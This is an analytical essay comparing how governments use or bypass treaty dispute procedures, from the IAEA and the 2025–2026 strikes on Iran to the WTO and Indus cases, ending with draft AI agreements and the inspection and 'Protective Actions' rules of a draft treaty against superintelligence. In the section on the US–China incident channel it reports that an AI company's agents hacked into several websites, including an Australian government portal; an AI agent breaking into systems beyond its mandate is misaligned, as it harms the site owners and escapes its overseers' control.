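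The IAEA stopped technical aid to Israel but did not suspend the country's membership. Citing declassified American documents, Iran's mission in Vienna claimed in 2026 that the United States had prevented a full suspension by threatening the IAEA's budget (Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

The strike destroyed the Osirak reactor, but it probably also persuaded Iraq to hide its later nuclear work. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists, concluded that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a much more determined programme in secret. Inspectors did not discover the programme's full extent until after the Gulf War. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been able to watch it. Defenders of the strike, however, argue that without it Iraq might have had a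 nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

### The attacks on Iran

On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. It put off deciding when to report this to the Security Council. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), Iran told the IAEA the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the visit never took place. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

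Israel must have planned such a large operation well before the vote. A 60-day period that Trump had set for negotiations had also just ended. The finding helped Israel make its case but probably did not cause the attack. Governments had not exhausted the other procedures either. The Board had not yet referred Iran to the Council, the Europeans had not triggered snapback, and American and Iranian negotiators planned to meet that weekend.

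Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an imminent threat to its existence. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. Israel could also point to Iran's calls for its destruction, the missiles the two countries fired at each other in 2024 and Iran's support for armed groups fighting Israel. The United States said it was defending Israel and removing the danger that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon.

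The legal case for the strikes is weak. Self-defence requires an armed attack or, in some governments' view, an imminent one. Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium, but American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The earlier missile exchanges do not easily justify bombing enrichment plants months later.

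A further objection is that the IAEA's members have declared in two resolutions that an armed attack on a nuclear facility "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute. Grossi cited them on the day the bombing began, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The attackers would dispute that Iran's purposes were peaceful. Unlike in 1981, the Council did not condemn the attack, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to do so.

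The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after Grossi had attended indirect American and Iranian talks in Geneva. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Business Times reports that Trump has long said the purpose of the war was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The most intense fighting ended in April, but by mid-November the two sides had not agreed on a settlement, and Trump suggested that he did not need one.

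### What the strikes did to inspections

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked at Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. They had checked nearly all of the 440.9 kg of uranium that the IAEA estimated Iran had enriched to 60%. That amount would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

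Some inspections resumed that autumn. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). They still could not enter the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the uranium and the damaged plants (JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025)). Iran immediately declared the Cairo agreement terminated. When the second war began in February, the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections.

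Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station, in June and September 2026. They have no access to any other declared facility, including about ten that the 2025 strikes did not affect. They do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use.

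The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site, but it can't verify this. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that its own intelligence is also incomplete.

Inspectors lost some of their access before the strikes. In February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 deal, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access, and barred them from the workshops that make its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). Iran has also chosen to keep inspectors out since the fighting subsided. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments say that no technical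 or nuclear safety problem prevents visits to the damaged sites.

Iran replies that inspections could help the United States and Israel choose their next targets. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA cannot demand access while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran has reason to fear another attack after two wars in nine months, but the locations of its main plants are already known, and secrecy would also help it if it wanted to move the uranium or enrich it further.

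The same ambiguity affects the referral of September 2026. Iran's foreign ministry said it had no basis because the attacks had caused the problems that the Board described as violations (bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)). That argument does not answer the original finding, which concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for years before the bombing, but it is a better answer to the newer complaint about access. Fisher and Mayhew had warned in 2023 that inspectors might be unable to verify material in a war zone even if the government had not diverted any.

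The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They destroyed or badly damaged its three main enrichment plants, and in October 2026 Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. But inspectors now know less about what remains of the programme, and they are much less likely to find a small secret plant that could turn the missing uranium into weapons material. Whether the strikes made a bomb less likely depends mainly on what Iran's leaders now want, and the attacks may have given them a stronger reason to want one.

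Iran has not formally left the NPT. In November the Iranian lawmaker Abolfazl Zohrevand claimed that the strikes had already pushed it out and that no announcement was necessary (TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). The treaty does not allow unannounced withdrawal, since a member must give three months' notice and state its reasons. If Iran did withdraw, its safeguards agreement would end too, and the IAEA could no longer use it as a legal basis for inspecting even Bushehr.

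## Why members act alone: the cases compared

Israel and the United States bombed Iran while the inspectors, the IAEA's Board and the Security Council could all still take further steps. In most of the other cases, too, governments had a procedure available but ignored it, withdrew from it or acted before it finished.

| Procedure | Who decides | Default rule | Time to a ruling | Who holds the evidence | Who enforces | What members did |
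|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE court | Conciliators, or arbitrators if both sides accept them | One side can start conciliation, and either can reject the result | Unknown | Both parties | Nobody | Filed no case up to March 2024 |
| WTO | Panels, then an appeals body that now has no members | Rulings take effect unless all members object, but an appeal now blocks them | 4 years 8 months in the 2018 steel case | Mostly public | The winner, through authorised tariffs | Filed 646 complaints, but also imposed tariffs before any ruling |
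| Law of the Sea arbitration (South China Sea) | Five arbitrators | The case goes ahead if one side stays away | 3½ years | Mostly public | Nobody | China boycotted the case and rejected the award |
| Indus Waters Treaty | A neutral expert or a court | The case goes ahead if one side stays away | Nearly 9 years in the current court case | Mostly India, which builds the dams | Nobody | Both accepted two early rulings; India later boycotted the court and suspended the treaty |
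| US–Russian arms control | Both governments together | Nothing happens unless both agree | No ruling possible | Each side's intelligence services | The other side, by leaving or rearming | The Soviet Union dismantled a radar; a missile dispute ended the INF Treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors report, and 41 governments judge | An inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments object; a finding of breach needs 28 votes | About two weeks to an inspection report | The accuser, then the inspectors | Members or the Security Council | Requested no challenge inspection; three members bombed Syria |
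| Nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal | 35 governments, then the Security Council | A majority can refer a case; one veto stops new sanctions, but under snapback one veto restored old ones | 5 and 15 months from finding to referral; 30 days for snapback | Inspectors and intelligence services | The Security Council and individual governments | Restored sanctions; Israel, which is outside the treaty, and the United States bombed Iran |

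Speed and a favourable default rule were not enough to make governments use a procedure. A challenge inspection is fast and very hard to block, yet no government has ever asked for one. The WTO is much slower but has had hundreds of cases. It is also the only one of these referees that can authorise the winner to retaliate.

### A simple decision rule

A government that thinks another has broken a treaty can compare its two main options with some arithmetic. It refers the dispute if

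(chance of winning × chance of compliance × stake) − cost of delay

is greater than

(chance that acting alone works × stake) − cost of retaliation.

Suppose the stake is worth 100 to the government. It has a 0.8 chance of winning, the loser has a 0.7 chance of complying, and waiting would reduce the government's payoff by 10. Acting alone has a 0.5 chance of working and would provoke retaliation that reduces the payoff by 30. The table works out this example and three variations, all with illustrative numbers.

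| Situation | Value of referral | Value of acting alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 56 − 10 = 46 | 50 − 30 = 20 | Refer |
| Delay costs 40 | 56 − 40 = 16 | 20 | Act alone |
| Chance of compliance is only 0.3 | 24 − 10 = 14 | 20 | Act alone |
| Chance of winning is only 0.1, and retaliation costs 60 | 7 − 10 = −3 | 50 − 60 = −10 | Neither |

With the starting numbers, the choice changes once the loss from delay exceeds 36. The last row resembles a suspected secret laboratory. Inspectors would probably find nothing and an attack would be dangerous, so the government puts up with its suspicion.

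A higher stake can lead a government to act alone because a loser with more to give up is less likely to comply. If the stake doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, referral is worth 102 and acting alone 70, so the government refers the dispute. If the chance of compliance also falls to 0.4, referral is worth only 54, and the government acts alone.

The rule treats the options as alternatives, although China used both against the American steel tariffs in 2018. It covers only the accuser's choice, but the accused also decides whether to appear and whether to obey. It leaves out what other governments do after a ruling, which was most of what the Philippines gained from its case, and long-term damage, such as the loss of inspections in Iran after the air strikes. Governments also have to guess the probabilities, and one that overestimates what its tariffs or air force can achieve will act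 alone more often than it should.

### Six explanations and the cases that fit them worst

**Delay** fits the 2018 steel dispute well as an explanation, because the rulings came years after the tariffs. It fits the chemical weapons case worst, because inspectors could have reported within about two weeks and nobody requested an inspection. A tribunal can reduce the harm from waiting by ordering a government to preserve the status quo, as the Indus court has tried to do at the Ratle dam.

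**Secret evidence.** Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to expose violations but hold back because doing so would reveal how they found out. An international organisation that can keep secrets may solve this problem by analysing and acting on the intelligence without publishing it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence with an international organisation risky for both the organisation and the intelligence agencies, but critical to effective verification. The US–Russian commissions had no such organisation to share evidence with.

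It also matters who has to make the accusation. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the nuclear treaty's organisation, the IAEA, carries out inspections itself. Its staff can therefore report a problem at an undeclared site on their own authority, whereas the chemical weapons inspectors must wait for one member to accuse another.

A government may stay silent about a violation even when its sources are safe. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken a treaty by showing that they are common and making them look more threatening to other states. Governments that want to preserve the rules therefore publicise violations selectively.

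Secret evidence explains unilateral action least well in trade disputes. Governments publish their tariffs, yet their trading partners still retaliated before any panel had ruled.

**Weak enforcement** does not explain why members obey some rulings and not others. Nobody could force China or India to obey, and neither did, but nobody could have enforced the Baglihar and Kishenganga decisions either, and India and Pakistan accepted both. Weak enforcement also does not explain why the Philippines sued. The Philippines had almost no chance of pushing the Chinese coast guard out by itself, so it probably saw even a ruling that China was likely to ignore as the better option.

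**Fear of precedent and lost control.** Guzman rejects the common claim that governments avoid referees to keep control of negotiations. They can keep negotiating until one of them prefers a ruling, and 35 to 40% of the WTO complaints he considered settled before a panel began work. His argument is convincing about control over the process but less so about control over the law, since the United States objected to WTO appeal rulings largely because they established interpretations it could not undo. Guzman's model allows for this problem by counting it as a mistake when a tribunal adds obligations the members never intended. He thinks the risk of such mistakes may explain why states keep binding referees out of open-ended agreements.

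Fear of losing control is a poor explanation for why governments don't use the OSCE's court. They passed over its non-binding conciliation and went to the ICJ, where they had less control.

**Unequal power.** A large country can absorb retaliation and can threaten a small one effectively. This explanation fits China's treatment of the Philippines and India's treatment of Pakistan. It fits the United States less well, because the United States has filed more WTO complaints than any other member. It fits US–Soviet arms control worst. The two countries were roughly equal in nuclear weapons, which made acting alone dangerous for both, yet neither would accept a referee.

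**Domestic politics.** Davis (2011), in *Why Adjudicate?*, argues that democratic accountability makes governments more likely to go to court, because a lawsuit shows an industry that its government takes the complaint seriously. Guzman adds that a leader who has to give way may prefer losing a case to conceding in talks, since he can blame the judges. Domestic pressure can also discourage governments from using referees. After the Pahalgam attack, for example, a lawsuit would hardly have satisfied the Indian public.

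If party politics explains why members act alone, changes of government should change policy, and they often have. The Philippines shelved its South China Sea award under Duterte and later revived it. But American opposition to the WTO's Appellate Body began under Obama and continued under Trump and Biden. Party politics cannot explain that continuity, but a lasting interest, such as protecting the steel industry, could.

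These explanations apply to different decisions. Delay and secret evidence mainly affect whether the injured government files a case. Weak enforcement and unequal power mainly affect whether the accused government obeys a ruling. A government that fears precedent may refuse to create a referee.

### Why a ruling can cost both sides

Guzman's own theory is about that earlier decision, whether to write a binding referee into a treaty through a compromissory clause. When a company loses a lawsuit, it usually pays the winner, so one side gains what the other loses. A state that loses before an international tribunal mainly loses reputation, and the winner gains nothing from that loss. A compromissory clause therefore makes breaches less common, but each remaining breach does more harm to the two countries taken together.

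His model can be simplified by assuming that two states are equally likely to break the treaty and by ignoring the small boost to their reputations from accepting a referee. Each then benefits from the clause if

*q* × [*P* − ½(*N* − *L*)] > ½ × (1 − *p* − *q*) × *R*

*P* is what each state gains if both comply, *N* is what a violator gains, *L* is what its victim loses, and *R* is the reputational loss after a ruling. Without the clause, both states comply with probability *p*, and the clause adds *q* to that probability. The left side is the benefit of better compliance, and the right side is each state's expected share of the reputational loss.

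Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *P* is 50, *N* is 80, *L* is 40, *R* is 20 and *p* is 0.7. If the clause raises the chance of compliance by 0.1, the benefit is 3 and the loss is 2, so the states should include it. If it raises the chance by only 0.03, the benefit falls to 0.9 and the loss rises to 2.7, so they should leave it out.

This is why Guzman expects few referees in high-stakes treaties. When a state's security is at risk, concern for its reputation hardly changes its behaviour, so a clause requiring a referee adds a burden without preventing many breaches. He rejects the usual explanation that losing such a case would harm a state too much, since the loser can ignore the judgment. He expects binding referees more often in treaties with many members, because the other members benefit from learning who cheats, and in treaties whose members are equally likely to break the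 rules.

The WTO and US–Russian arms control fit these predictions, but the Indus treaty does not. It has only two members, the stakes are very high, and India, as the upstream country, has far more opportunity to break it than Pakistan does. Yet the treaty provides for both a neutral expert and a court.

The model also assumes that a state suffers the full loss of reputation even if it refuses to appear. The boycotts suggest that the loss depends on the audience, since the Philippines has won far more public support for its award than Pakistan has.

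Guzman limits his theory to the drafting of treaties, so it doesn't directly explain why governments leave an existing court unused. In a 2001 draft of the article, he adds only that a state that expects to lose is unlikely to agree to a tribunal once a dispute has begun. But similar reasoning may apply to countries that depend on each other. If a public ruling would damage a partner without compensating the winner, the injured government may prefer to complain quietly, as trade partners in South America often do.

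### Can treaties work without punishment?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments tend to keep their treaties and that sanctions contribute little. Officials save time by following a rule instead of recalculating its costs and benefits each time. Negotiators adapt a treaty to its members' interests, and governments feel obliged to obey the law.

According to what political scientists call the management school, most breaches are not deliberate. The agreement's text may be ambiguous, the changes it requires may take time, or a government may be unable to carry them out. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide, for example, has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes money and expertise. Sanctions don't solve such problems, and they are expensive and hard to organise. The school's supporters recommend clearer rules, more openness, technical help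 and better ways of talking through disputes.

Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that the evidence for a general habit of compliance is thin. They ask how anyone could weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they cite the American political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of US foreign policy and found only 40 "theoretically interesting" cases in which the country seriously questioned whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. The United States alleged many Soviet arms control violations, but Chayes and Chayes regard only the Krasnoyarsk radar as beyond reasonable dispute.

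Even the Krasnoyarsk dispute may have begun with an ambiguity in the ABM Treaty, which allowed such radars only on the "periphery" of a country. The Soviet Union had already built some as far as 400 km from its border. The United States did not react, which some observers thought encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next one even further inland. Either an early discussion of what "periphery" meant or an early threat might have prevented the dispute.

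Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think the management school has misread it. They compare governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it chooses easier pieces. Governments may comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. Downs and his co-authors call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

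They illustrate the problem with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on their assumptions, but the general point is that deeper treaties need stronger punishment.

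They then look for deep treaties without enforcement and find few. For instance, the 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Their best positive example is oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The fisheries deal of April 1995 that ended the dispute over the *Estai* also combined detailed checks with heavy fines.

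The tanker case does not isolate the effect of punishment, because inspecting a ship's tanks is also much easier than catching the ship discharging oil at sea. Downs and colleagues agree that this ease of checking was critical, but they doubt it would have worked without the threat of detention.

The INF Treaty is harder for them to explain, because it required deep cuts but had no enforcement provisions. They suggest that these and other deep cuts reflected the transformation of the Soviet Union more than the treaties. That is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which took effect more than three years before the Soviet Union broke up. But the treaty's later history supports them, because neither the commission nor the prospect of American withdrawal stopped Russia once it wanted missiles of the banned range.

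The management school is more persuasive when neither side gains much from the breach. Private talks worked in the dispute over Soviet air-defence radars in the 1970s, and informal questions have settled many problems over chemical weapons declarations. Neither approach changed Syria's behaviour under Assad, who was using the banned weapons to fight a war.

Strong enforcement can provoke political resistance, which neither school fully deals with. The WTO made its rulings almost automatic, and its most powerful member then disabled the appeals system. Downs and his colleagues come close to predicting this. They argue that leaders keep penalties moderate because they expect to break the rules themselves when an important industry demands protection. The WTO's refusal to compensate for past harm fits that argument.

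### Settling before the ruling

A referee can influence a dispute it never decides. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Busch and Reinhardt 2000) explains early settlement in trade disputes as bargaining within an institution that cannot enforce its decisions. Citing their work, Guzman reports that 43% of WTO complaints had led to a panel. The true share was probably higher, since some recent complaints had not yet had time to reach one.

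The threat of a ruling can be more effective than the ruling itself. An accused government can avoid public blame by making a concession before the decision, but it has less to gain from giving way once it has been blamed. Retaliation, or the threat of it, can prolong the pressure, as the EU's threat did after the 2003 steel ruling. Appeals into the void probably weaken the pressure from the start.

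A settlement may also help only the country that complained. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines trade in the disputed products after WTO complaints filed from 1995 to 2011. When the parties settled early and in private, the complainant's trade gained disproportionately more than other members' trade. The difference disappeared when a ruling had made the facts public and was much smaller when other members took part in the dispute. In a weapons treaty, a private deal between two members could leave the rest exposed to the same danger.

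### When governments used a referee and obeyed it

The clearest successes are the 2003 steel ruling, the Baglihar and Kishenganga decisions, and the award that divided the Bay of Bengal between India and Bangladesh. In each case one government could start the procedure alone, and the other could not block the result. The accused government took part and had some influence over the proceedings. The facts concerned tariffs, dam designs and coastlines, which the judges could examine without exposing intelligence sources. The steel and dam rulings came within about three years.

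Most importantly, the losing states could tolerate what compliance required of them. The United States gave up a temporary tariff, and India changed its dams but kept them. India lost most of the disputed area in the Bay of Bengal, but it gained a settled boundary with a neighbour it wanted good relations with.

Countries were more likely to comply if someone other than the judges could still reward them for complying or punish them for refusing after the ruling. The EU still had its tariffs ready when the United States lost the steel case. Slovenia, however, had lost its leverage over Croatia, which joined the EU four years before it rejected the award on their border.

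The orchestra problem applies to these successes too. Governments may have let referees decide these disputes because they could accept losing them, so the same procedure might not work in a more serious dispute. No government in the cases compared gave up something it considered vital to its security because a referee ordered it to.

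## How draft AI agreements would settle disputes

Nobody has negotiated a treaty against building superintelligence, which would require governments to give up something that many of them may consider vital to their security. By late 2026 governments had agreed only on weaker measures, such as a European convention on AI and human rights and a promise by the United States and China to warn each other about serious incidents. Private researchers have drafted more detailed dispute procedures.

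### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention's members must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 29, members in a dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can also turn to the Conference of the Parties, where all members meet, but it can only help them reach a friendly settlement. Neither side can take the other to a court or arbitrator without its agreement.

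The convention would have little effect on a race to build powerful AI even with a stronger clause. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States signed it in 2024, but China did not take part in the negotiations.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses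 Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

Each statement contains one sentence about the channel. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu also asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

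The November talks did not settle these points in public. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, without explaining what these would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

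The channel would let one government warn the other. It provides no way to complain about a breach, and the two governments have published no limits on AI development that either could break.

Even a warning system needs deadlines. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, warned that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

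The victim of such an intrusion may not notice it, and the company responsible may want to finish its own investigation before telling anyone. A notification rule would therefore need two time limits, one for the company to tell its own government and one for that government to tell the victim's. If each limit were 48 hours, the victim's government would hear within four days of the company's discovery. The rule could not make the company discover sooner what its agents had done, and an agreement between only China and the United States would not cover Australia.

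### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, goes much further. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and suggest that states start with confidence-building and transparency measures. A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two drafts have the same structure and most of the same limits, but they give power to very different councils.

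Both versions ban using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train an AI model. Governments must report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. They must also keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove beforehand that a particular training run would produce one, so the draft presumes that any AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence.

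This presumption would make disputes easier to decide, because inspectors would measure computing power instead of judging a government's intentions. But it would also make a modest breach as serious in law as a large one. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, used four to five times as much computing power as the draft would allow.

### From a complaint to an inspection

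The version on the book's website sets out the dispute procedure in Articles X to XII. Under Article XI, a member that suspects a violation notifies the accused government, the treaty's new agency and its Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help decide it and can request a challenge inspection.

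The table adds up the shortest route through these steps.

| Stage | Deadline | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The accused acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 1½ days |
| The accused explains itself | 5 days | 5 days, or 6½ if the period starts after the acknowledgement |
| The accuser goes to the Council | None | Unknown |
| The Council votes on an inspection | None | Unknown |
| Both governments approve the inspectors | None | Unknown |
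| The accused opens the site | 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection | At least 6 days, or 7½ |
| The inspectors finish and report | None | Unknown |
| The Council decides whether there was a violation | None | Unknown |

Six days is the minimum if the Council votes at once and nobody argues about the inspectors. When the Council considers changes to technical limits, the draft requires it to vote if it has not reached consensus within 24 hours. If the same rule applied to inspections, the whole route would take at most seven or eight and a half days, provided that the accuser applied immediately and the inspectors were ready.

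A government that wants to act quickly can skip the complaint, because Article X lets members request an inspection directly. The site would have to open 24 hours after the agency called the inspection, but the Council would still have no deadline for approving it.

The Council can also propose an inspection based on analysis by the agency's own staff, even if no government has made an accusation. The staff would collect intelligence from member governments and reports from whistleblowers, to whom members must offer asylum. This could help because governments are reluctant to make accusations themselves, which may be one reason nobody has used the chemical weapons inspections that Article X copies.

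The accused also has much less time to hide evidence with a 24-hour limit than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that period, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A government could still stop a training run and delete files, but it could hardly remove a large data centre.

The weakest point is probably the choice of inspectors, because both the accused and the accuser must approve the team. The agency must work with member governments to maintain lists of acceptable inspectors, but the text has no fallback if the accused rejects everyone. The United States used a similar gap to block a NAFTA panel.

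Article X also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, though a majority of the Council can change the limit. The cap protects governments from harassment, but a country with hundreds of suspected sites might need more inspections.

### Could a violation finish first?

The answer depends on how much computing power the violator has. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. If a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s ran at half that speed, it would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in

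10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 202,000 seconds,

or about 2.3 days. The violator could cross the limit before its five days for an explanation had run out. With 1,000 chips, crossing the limit would take 23 days, and an inspection might come in time.

A training run that only just crosses the limit would produce nothing unusual by 2025 standards, so failing to stop it in time would not necessarily be dangerous. A run a thousand times larger would take almost eight months even on 100,000 chips, so a procedure lasting a week or two could interrupt it if somebody noticed it early enough. This reasoning depends on dangerous systems continuing to need a great deal of computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, which is why their draft also restricts research.

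### Two councils, two default rules

Article III determines whether an inspection would happen at all, and the two versions differ most here.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected governments | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Approving an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
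| Can the accused vote? | Nothing prevents it | Nothing prevents it, so it can block the inspection |
| A reported training run below the ban | Goes ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this | Needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Information about reported runs | The agency keeps it secret unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |

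The Council has 15 members, and its permanent members have no veto. Article X requires a majority of the Council to approve an inspection. If that means a majority of all 15 members, the accuser needs eight votes, and a member that stays away helps the accused. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so six governments could also prevent a vote by not attending. If the accused is on the Council, it would need only five allies to do this. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on an inspection, and the drafters could have copied that rule too.

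The two-member council could order an inspection in any third country if the United States and China agreed, but either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The consensus rule therefore gives no protection against the two countries most able to break the agreement, which is a serious defect in a treaty meant to reassure them about each other.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China verify compliance in parallel, using their own intelligence as well as inspectors. Their rule for reported training runs also favours caution, since a run cannot start until inspectors from both countries approve it in writing. If the two sides disagreed, a reported run could not go ahead, but neither could an inspection of a run that a government was hiding.

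Defenders of the small council argue that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a body with fewer members can change the rules faster. They are probably right that neither country would easily accept being outvoted. The majority-vote version would work better if both countries joined, but the American record suggests this is unlikely. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals system because it disliked the rulings, and its own law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection.

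The two versions also differ in who sees the agency's information. Governments might be more open with an agency that keeps information to itself until it finds a violation. Sharing everything with the United States and China would give each better evidence about the other, but also details of its rival's AI research.

Taiwan would be a difficult case under either version. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards. But Taiwan would have no vote on the Council, where China would have one, and it could not file complaints, because Article XI gives that right only to members.

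### Penalties and Protective Actions

Under Article XI of the website version, if the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or restrictions, or require the offender to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The Council is therefore partly a binding referee, but its members are governments, and the accused government may vote on its own case. A simple majority is enough for these decisions. A government found in violation has no tribunal to appeal to.

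Article XII authorises Protective Actions, which may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. Any member may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target need not be a member, and a state that withdraws can still be targeted. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision.

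The text requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the acting state must try to limit harm to civilians. It must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

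None of these conditions requires the Council's permission or a finding that anyone broke the treaty. The Council reviews each action afterwards, with no deadline. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. The United States or China could block such a finding against itself, because the two-member council decides by consensus.

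According to Article I, the dispute process exists "to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". Short deadlines could serve that purpose, since a government has less reason to attack if it expects an answer within a week. But the draft sets its shortest deadlines for the accused and sets no deadline for the Council. A government that feared the Council would be slow could describe the situation as time-sensitive and act alone. The draft encourages this reading by arguing that the speed of the threat may justify pre-emptive self-defence.

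### Should a treaty authorise force?

The legal objection is that a treaty cannot create an exception to the UN Charter. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51, but training an AI model is not an armed attack. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. Members might argue, controversially, that they had consented in advance to attacks on their own territory, but countries outside the treaty would not have consented.

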